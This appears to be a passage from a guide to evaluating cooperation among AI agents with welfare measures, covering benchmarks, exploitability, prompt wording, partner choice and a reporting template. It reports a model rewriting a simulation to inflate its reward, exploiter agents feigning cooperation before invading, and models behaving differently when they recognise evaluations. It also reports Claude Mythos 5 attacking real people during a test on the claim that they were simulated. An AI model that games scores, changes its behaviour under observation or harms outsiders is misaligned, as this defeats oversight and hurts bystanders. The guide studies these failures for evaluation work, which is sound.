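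Published figures for the price of anarchy are usually worst-case limits. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* cites a proof that any equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction keeps at least 63.2% of the best achievable welfare, which is a price of anarchy of at most 1.58. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a limit of 2 for a market in which firms may all rely on the same algorithm, for example in hiring. They call this close to optimal, but a limit of 2 still allows half the achievable welfare to be lost. Some games have no limit. In an example from *Cities at Play* (2026), people who choose where to live all end up in one neighbourhood, and the price of anarchy is (1 + δ) ÷ (2δ), which is about 50 when δ is 0.01 and grows without bound as δ approaches zero.

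### Four measures for a shared resource

Perolat and colleagues argued in 2017 that no single number could describe a group of agents with mixed motives. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect apples, which grew back faster when more apples remained nearby. An agent could also hit another with a beam that removed it from the game for 25 steps. The researchers tracked four measures:

| Measure | How they calculated it |
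|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward of all agents ÷ number of steps |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards |
| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collected rewards |
| Peace | Average number of agents in the game at each step |

At first the agents moved randomly and left plenty of apples. As they got better at collecting them, they stripped the area bare, and efficiency fell to less than half its starting level. Then they learned to remove one another. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any time. An evaluator who looked only at peace, the closest of the four measures to a cooperation rate, would have missed this recovery, and one who looked only at efficiency would have missed the fighting that produced it.

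The equality formula fails when rewards can be negative. For two agents with rewards of 1 and −2, it gives 2.5, which is higher than its value for perfect equality. Researchers who reuse it in games with costs or fines need to check for negative rewards.

### Welfare Diplomacy and exploitability

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for language models, tested whether a group could reach high welfare and also defend it. It changed the board game Diplomacy so that conquest was no longer the goal. Each year, a player earned one point for every supply centre it controlled beyond the number of its military units. All seven players could therefore do well by disarming, but a disarmed player was easy to invade.

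The researchers measured Nash welfare as the seventh root of the product of the seven players' average yearly points, with a baseline of 0. One player's low score reduces this measure sharply. If six players average 10 points a year and one averages 0.1, the ordinary average is 8.6 but Nash welfare is 5.2. If the last player gets nothing, Nash welfare is 0.

They compared the models with players that moved at random and with a scripted policy that set an upper limit. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, both long outdated, beat the random players when playing against copies of themselves. Many of the other models did no better than random.

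High welfare among copies doesn't show what happens when somebody cheats, so the researchers also estimated exploitability, which is how much others can gain at an agent's expense by not cooperating. For each coalition, they calculated how much each member would gain by switching to an exploiting strategy and took the smallest gain. The exploitability score was the largest of these values across the coalitions they tried. Suppose everyone normally gets 10 points. A lone exploiter who gets 16 gains 6, so the value for that coalition is 6. If two exploiters get 14 and 12, they gain 4 and 2, so the value is 2.

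The exploiters behaved like the GPT-4 agents until the others had disarmed or three years had passed, and then invaded. Even a single exploiter profited, and its victims kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after the attacks began. Each group of exploiters played only one game, so the exact scores are uncertain.

Exploitability measures the exploiter's gain, which may be smaller than the victim's loss. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns the defector 1 extra point and leaves the cooperator with 2 fewer. Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee high welfare. Two agents that always defect can't be exploited, but they earn only half of what they would if both cooperated. Evaluators therefore need to measure both welfare and exploitability.

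### Counting how often agents reach the best outcome

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a welfare measure to 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario has the structure of one of six simple games. Its main score, utilitarian accuracy, is the share of cases in which two copies of a model reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. The average across 15 models was 61%.

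A chance baseline changes how this result looks. In a prisoner's dilemma, only one of the four possible outcomes is best, so two players who toss coins reach it 25% of the time. In a coordination game, two outcomes are equally good, so the same players reach one of them 50% of the time. The normalised score in the table uses chance as its baseline.

| Game | Models' average | Chance | Normalised score |
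|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 25% | 0.29 |
| Stag hunt (cooperation pays only if both do it) | 57% | 25% | 0.43 |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match but prefer different options) | 47% | 50% | −0.06 |
| Coordination | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

The models had the same accuracy in the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, but this was clearly better than chance in one game and slightly worse than chance in the other.

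Cobben and colleagues also checked Nash welfare and the worst-off rule. All three rules picked the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios. They differed only in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down but both suffer badly if neither does. The rules probably agreed so often because the games were symmetric, and in symmetric games the outcome with the highest total often treats both players equally. In other cases the choice of rule can matter, as outcomes A and B show.

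The payoffs also have limits. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and assigned each player a number from −10 to 10 for every outcome. Two people checked whether 30 of the scenarios matched the intended games, but this doesn't test whether the numbers reflect the real stakes. The researchers say the exact numbers affect the score only in Chicken. A bigger limit is that the formula adds up only the two players' payoffs, so civilians harmed by autonomous weapons count only if their losses affect a player's number.

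Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a group loses when it misses the best outcome. In Chicken, a small loss from one player backing down may count as the same failure as a disaster for both players. Telling models that binding contracts were in place raised average accuracy across all the games by 3 points. But in Chicken, the share of cases in which neither player backed down rose from 6% to 38%, because models that expected the other player to back down often didn't do so themselves.

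### Welfare scores can be gamed

Giving AI systems more detailed welfare measures can help them improve. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program that controlled ten agents, then revise it three times after seeing the results. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from the section on coalitions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs reached an average efficiency of 1.79 when the model saw only the average reward, and 2.75 when it also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 1.14 to 1.37. In a simpler apple-gathering game, the extra measures made almost no difference.

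Gallego argues that too little cleaning and too much cleaning can produce the same average reward. The extra measures distinguish the two cases because too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. This explanation is plausible, but each condition had only three runs, and Gemini's results with and without the extra measures overlapped.

The same study shows how a high score can be meaningless. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat, and it wrote programs that altered the simulation instead of playing by its rules. The most effective attacks raised one agent's reward from 17 to about 1,000, a 59-fold increase over a baseline in which the other nine agents followed a simple strategy and never cleaned. When the other agents ran better programs, the increase was 9.6-fold.

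One attack made apples appear at every step. Efficiency reached 5.99, more than twice the best average from honest play, and sustainability was also higher than in any honest set-up. These figures imply that the nine agents that didn't cheat averaged about 555 points each. Counting every agent's points and checking for inequality would not have exposed the attack, because every agent received more points.

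Gallego found no sign that the models cheated in the main experiments, where nobody had asked them to, but a system that optimises a welfare score could find the same shortcut. Evaluators can prevent agents from changing the simulation, and they can calculate the highest total that the rules allow. A normalised score above 1 then means the calculation is wrong or the agents have broken the rules.

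## Design and report the evaluation

To find out whether agents cooperate because it helps, an evaluator has to include a game in which cooperation doesn't help. In the four-agent public goods game, the evaluator can do this by changing only the multiplier, m. Each contributed token raises the group's total when m is 1.6 and lowers it when m is 0.8. If the prompts are otherwise identical, any difference in contributions beyond chance comes from the multiplier.

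### An invented example

Suppose groups of two types of agent, X and Y, play both versions. All the figures for X and Y are invented.

| Group | Cooperation rate, m = 1.6 | Cooperation rate, m = 0.8 | Average rate | Total, m = 1.6 | Total, m = 0.8 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 123.2 | 66.4 | 94.8 |
| Y | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 113.6 | 79.2 | 96.4 |
| Best possible | 100% | 0% | 50% | 128 | 80 | 104 |

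X cooperates more than twice as much as Y but has slightly lower average welfare. X falls furthest below the best total when m is 0.8, by 13.6 tokens, and Y does so when m is 1.6, by 14.4 tokens.

Evaluators can summarise the difference with a response gap, which is the cooperation rate when contributing helps minus the rate when it doesn't. The gap is 5 points for X, 65 for Y and 100 for the best possible group. This measure is only a proposal, and researchers would still have to show that it predicts behaviour outside games.

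The gap doesn't measure how much the agents contribute. It is zero both for agents that never contribute and for agents that always contribute, but their average totals are 80 and 96. Y's gap of 65 could also come from rates of 100% and 35%, which would raise its average total to 101.2.

Average welfare depends on which versions the evaluator picks. In this pair, a token adds 0.6 to the total when contributing helps and removes only 0.2 when it doesn't. If m were 0.4 in the harmful version and the contributions stayed the same, X would average 81.2 and Y 95.6. With the original pair, X would have the higher average if contributing helped in more than 57% of the situations the agents faced. Evaluators should therefore report each version separately and say how often they expect each situation to occur in use.

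### Add outsiders and a game without a dilemma

Two more versions help show whose payoffs an agent is responding to, which the pair doesn't show. In one, m is 1.6 but each contributed token reduces an outsider's payoff by 1, and the prompt states this loss. In the other, m is 5, so even a selfish agent should contribute. The evaluator records the outsider's losses in every game, along with the players' payoffs.

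| m = 1.6 | m = 0.8 | m = 1.6, outsider loses 1 per token | m = 5 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives | Habit, or a response to the wording |
| Gives | Keeps | Gives | Gives | Concern for the players' total |
| Gives | Keeps | Keeps | Gives | Concern for everyone's total |
| Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Gives | Concern for its own payoff |
| Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Habit, or a misunderstanding |

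These readings apply to a one-round game or to the last round of a longer one. In earlier rounds, a selfish agent may contribute to encourage the others to do the same.

### A published test with the same logic

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which contributing is sometimes pointless. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Contributing an equal share of the target leaves each player with 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 36 units at a 10% risk and 4 at a 90% risk, so reaching the target is worthwhile only at the higher risk. The break-even point is 50%, and at zero risk a contribution helps nobody.

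The table gives the average contribution per player when all six ran on the same model.

| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, selfish goal stated | 10% risk, selfish goal stated | 90% risk, selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
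| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed to preventing a catastrophe even when its risk was zero. That prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target, so the models might have been following an instruction. A neutral prompt without those phrases changed little. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered stopped most of these contributions at zero risk, but with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to the full share at 90%.

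Wording may still explain some of the waste. The original prompt also hinted twice at an equal split, and the researchers tested a version without those hints only at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. Strong risk aversion could justify contributing at 10% risk but not at zero, where they didn't test this version.

The study also shows why a success rate can't replace a welfare measure. With the original prompt, groups running on Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game. But averaged over all risk levels, the expected payoff per player was 20 units for Gemini and only 5 for Grok, because Grok kept contributing after its group had reached the target.

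Models do respond to benefits in some games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents played a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar they were to their partner. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference, which is the right result. When cooperating gave the partner more but took the same amount from the agent, models began to cooperate at lower levels of similarity. Both payoff changes are useful additions to a paired test.

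### Use neutral action names, and swap them

An agent may choose an action because its name sounds good. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with A and B. They also removed the name of the prisoner's dilemma, which the models had probably seen in training.

The letters used to label actions can affect behaviour. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) studied a game in which companies choose between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development, with the actions labelled P and Q and the same game told through different stories. When P meant safe, behaviour under six stories differed from behaviour in the plain version, but none of those differences appeared when Q meant safe. The comparison is imperfect because the study didn't use the same random seeds for both letter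 assignments, and the model had failed a comprehension test. An evaluator can avoid the seed problem by running every game twice with the same seeds, swapping the letters the second time.

Only the names should be neutral. The prompt still has to state what each action does to outsiders, which CoopEval's prompts left out.

### Vary the partners

Copies of one model can coordinate by all following the same habit. In the study by Huynh and colleagues, six Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the Gemini agents had left no margin.

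Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that models generally cooperate more with partners described as similar to them, and that it makes little difference whether the similarity score is meaningful or arbitrary. A test that uses copies of the same model should therefore record whether the prompt told the agents that they were copies.

There is also no neutral way to average over partners. As Tewolde and colleagues point out, performance in such games always depends on the population of partners, and a simple average assumes that all partners are equally common. Reporting results for each partner lets readers weight them by the mix of partners they expect.

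The third kind of partner is an exploiter. An agent that always defects is a weak exploiter, since most models soon stop cooperating with it. Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train greedy agents that exploited GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model run with little reasoning. They call an agent robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner isn't cooperating. They also trained agents that cooperated with each other and withstood a new opponent trained to beat them, so robustness doesn't require constant defection. *SODE* (2026), a framework for testing repeated prisoner's dilemmas, also warns of the opposite failure, in which reasoning models give up cooperation for short-term gains.

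In the four-agent game, an evaluator can replace one agent with an exploiter and record its gain separately from the other three agents' losses.

### Check comprehension separately

An agent can return a valid action without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues put 685 test outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, through a comprehension check before interpreting any play:

| Task | Correct |
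|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the game | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

This model would have passed a quiz about the rules alone. Stronger models probably do better, but the evaluator has to check each one. Format errors need a separate score because Qwen followed the requested one-line format in only 32.1% of outputs, yet the researchers could recover an answer from all of them.

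A model can answer questions about a game correctly without using that knowledge when it plays. Huynh and colleagues asked agents whether contributing an equal share or giving nothing would earn more on average. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models usually answered correctly at different risk levels, yet they contributed nearly the same amount at every level. Confusion may explain why a model that fails the quiz wastes tokens, but habit or risk aversion is a better explanation when the model passes.

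Asking agents questions can also change the behaviour under study, so it is safer to ask them in separate calls. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had small models play in groups of four with a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, they asked agents what others typically gave and what people ought to give, and the agents saw their own answers again in later rounds. This raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10. When Huynh and colleagues asked their questions in separate calls and kept the answers out of the game, average contributions moved by at most half a unit out of 40.

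### Test whether the model recognises the evaluation

A game with tokens and multipliers looks like an experiment, and a model that recognises it as one may behave differently than it would in real use. Reading the transcripts won't settle whether the model recognised the test, because it can do so without saying so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank analysis, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned it in only 2.3% of interactions.

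Noticing a test is separate from behaving differently because of it. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" to mean consistent behaviour in and out of tests. Anthropic had reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

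Paired prompts can provide an estimate of how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being evaluated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared prompts that differed only in one added line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the method suits the public goods game well. If the line raises contributions at both multipliers, the model may be trying to look cooperative, whereas if it raises them only when contributing helps, the model may be trying harder to do the right thing.

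The difference is probably an underestimate, because a model may suspect it is being tested even without the line. The line may also work as a hint to behave well.

Evaluators should keep bad results even when the agent suspected it was being tested. During a July 2026 evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the setting and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. An agent that harms outsiders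 in a game because it believes they aren't real could also mistake real people for simulated ones after deployment.

### Measure properties, reasoning and messages

Cecilia Tilli, who wrote the Cooperative AI Foundation's essay on agent properties, argues against making whole cooperation scenarios the basis of agent evaluations. Simple games generalise poorly, and complex ones make it hard to tell a willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Tilli would split the work in two: measure how far an agent has a particular property, and study how that property affects outcomes in groups. The suggested properties fall into five clusters:

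- basic motives, such as altruism and spite
- understanding of itself and others
- communication and commitment
- understanding and following of norms
- strategic ability, including resistance to exploitation

This approach helps with cooperation that comes from strategic incompetence, which Tilli warns could give false reassurance. Agent X may contribute at both multipliers because it wants to help but can't work out when contributing helps. If so, a more capable successor could behave much better. But if X contributes only because it can't see how to pursue its own interest, that successor could contribute nothing. The cooperation rate is consistent with both predictions, so the evaluator has to test X's motives and its understanding of payoffs with separate tasks.

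Tilli doesn't claim that every listed property is desirable. For example, an agent that keeps its commitments is a better teammate but also a better cartel member. Tilli also concedes that a badly defined property could make past results useless, and sees scenario tests as a way to check whether agents with certain properties behave as predicted.

Another addition is to score what agents think and say as well as what they do. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, did this for 11 models and 50 people in 24 games. Fixed rules score the actions, and a language model judges the written reasoning and the messages. In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the scores for Kimi K2 Thinking were:

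| Rounds | Cooperative behaviour | Concern for others in reasoning | Self-interest in reasoning | Strength of commitments in messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 22 |

Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in round 10, which both players knew was the last. A record of actions by round would have shown the defection too, but the reasoning and messages gave an earlier warning because they changed from round 4, while the actions hardly did. This is one episode chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

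The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning can be unreliable, that the judge may have blind spots, and that the method costs more than scoring outcomes. Agreement between the three scores isn't evidence of good outcomes, since cartel members can plan to raise prices, tell one another so, and then raise them.

### Test dispositions and institutions together

Researchers disagree about whether to rely on agents disposed to help or on rules that reward helping. Tewolde argues for rules because whoever runs a platform where agents from many companies meet can't assume that all of them received the same moral instruction, or that they would follow it under pressure to earn more. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, reply that rules alone leave some welfare unrealised.

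In their example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute, but it can't verify effort, so both contribute and both do mediocre work. More generally, a contract can distinguish only some situations and must apply the same rule to all those it can't tell apart. For a contract M, the paper defines the cooperation gap as

Δ(M) = E[W* − W(M)].

W* is the highest total payoff available in a situation, W(M) is the total in the best equilibrium that selfish agents can reach under the contract, and E is the average over possible situations. The main theorem is that Δ(M) is greater than zero for every contract the designer could write.

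The theorem rests on the strong assumption that, whatever the contract, there is some chance of a situation in which the best outcome isn't an equilibrium for selfish agents. In that situation even the best equilibrium falls short of the best outcome, so the gap follows almost immediately. The main question is whether the assumption holds in a particular deployment. The researchers say it fails when contracts can cover everything relevant or can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. They consider complete contracts unrealistic, which is plausible for work whose quality is hard to check but less plausible for a simple token transfer.

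The proposed remedy is an agent that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the players' total payoff. With a large enough λ, the outcome with the highest total becomes an equilibrium, though agents still have to recognise the situation and settle on it. The paper's definition of a social dilemma assumes that cooperating always increases this total. But the total covers only the players, so the remedy would make a cartel worse. In the drinks market from the section on pricing, two sellers who cared about their joint profit would both charge the cartel price.

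The experiments included a prisoner's dilemma in which a contract could enforce cooperation but not effort. The table gives the average score of five models for total payoff, where 100 is the best possible.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| None | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

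Under the enforced contract, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but reached the best total in only 40% of games. In a stag hunt with the same hidden effort, the figures were 98% and 32%. An evaluator who counted cooperative actions would have judged the contracts a success, even though the agents saved effort in ways the contracts couldn't detect. Without hidden effort, the loss shrank to 16 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

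These results support the claim that contracts leave gaps for selfish agents. They are weaker evidence that agents need special prosocial values. Agents told to maximise the group's total did so, which partly shows that they follow instructions. Agents with no such instruction did badly when they couldn't make agreements, but scored nearly 90 when they could make even an unenforced one. The researchers also warn that one selfish agent among prosocial ones can cause a collapse.

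Contracts can even reduce welfare while improving another score. In the paper's fishing game, with no prosocial agents and a predictable fish stock, enforced contracts made the fish last 8.3 months on average, compared with 6.2 without them. But efficiency fell from 0.84 to 0.65 because the agents set catch limits far too low and rarely revised them.

An evaluation can test both sides of the dispute by running each game with and without the planned rules, under each of the three instructions in the table. A platform operator who can't choose the agents should pay most attention to the selfish row. A company that runs every agent itself can rely more on the other two rows, as long as the total includes outsiders.

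### Cost, realism and harms without a number

Four versions of the game, three kinds of partner, and prompts with and without the benchmark notice make 24 combinations. Testing them all with 30 ten-round games each takes 720 games and 28,800 decisions. An evaluator can instead run all four versions with copies as partners, then repeat only the basic pair with each of the other partners and with the notice. This takes 10 combinations and 12,000 decisions, but it won't detect effects that appear only when two changes occur together.

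Thirty games are enough to detect large differences. If the contribution rate varies between games with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the response gap is about 10 points. That is small enough to distinguish Y's gap of 65 points from X's gap of 5, but not X's gap from zero. Each game counts as one independent observation, because agents react to one another within a game and its 40 decisions are therefore not independent.

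Willis and colleagues had models write their strategies as code, which cuts the cost further and lets people inspect a strategy before anyone uses it. But this tests the strategy a model writes down, which may differ from how the model acts when it makes each decision live.

A stronger objection is that token games are too artificial to predict anything. They are best at isolating causes, such as whether the multiplier or the wording drives contributions. The evaluator can then test whether a game's result predicts behavior in a realistic task. For example, a model might stop contributing when the prompt says an outsider loses. If the same model then overcharges customers in a simulated shop, the game result doesn't carry over, and the shop result should count for more.

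Some harms, such as lost privacy or trust, have no agreed value in tokens. A cooperation rate doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves the harm out. The evaluator can instead report how large the missing harm would have to be to change the conclusion. When m is 1.6, X's total is 9.6 higher than Y's, but X contributes 16 more tokens. If each contributed token does more than 0.6 tokens' worth of unrecorded harm, Y is better. Where even a rough value would be arbitrary, the evaluator can count events, such as the number of customers whose data the agents exposed, and report them beside the total.

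### A reporting template

Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card" for cooperation rules, based on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. It would list what a mechanism requires, what it guarantees, how it performed and which safety failures occurred. The template below is a similar card for an evaluation. It still includes the cooperation rate, to help explain the welfare results. For example, a high rate when contributing does harm suggests habit or confusion. When contributing helps, a low rate from a model that passed the comprehension check suggests selfishness or distrust of its partners.

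| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that the evaluation should inform, and how often each kind of situation will occur in use |
| Affected parties | Principals and outsiders whose results count, and anyone left out |
| Payoffs | The full formula, including outsiders' losses, with the baseline and the best achievable total |
| Welfare | The total and each party's result in every version (X: 123.2 and 66.4; Y: 113.6 and 79.2) |
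| Response gap | The rate when contributing helps minus the rate when it doesn't (X: 5 points; Y: 65 points) |
| Partners | Separate results with copies, other models and exploiters, including what exploiters gain and others lose |
| Wording | Action names, results with the names swapped, and any goal stated in the prompt |
| Rules | Contracts, monitoring or penalties in force, and results without them |
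| Comprehension | Share of correct answers for each type of question, and whether the agents saw their answers during play |
| Evaluation awareness | Change in behaviour when the prompt says that the game is a test |
| Reasoning and messages | Signs of planning against others, and how often the judge agreed with people |
| Uncertainty | Number of independent games, and a margin of error for each main result |
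| Unmeasured harms | A list of them, and the size at which each would change the conclusion |
| Diagnostic: cooperation rate | The labelled action, and its rate by version, partner and round, without pooling (X: 90% and 85%; Y: 70% and 5%) |
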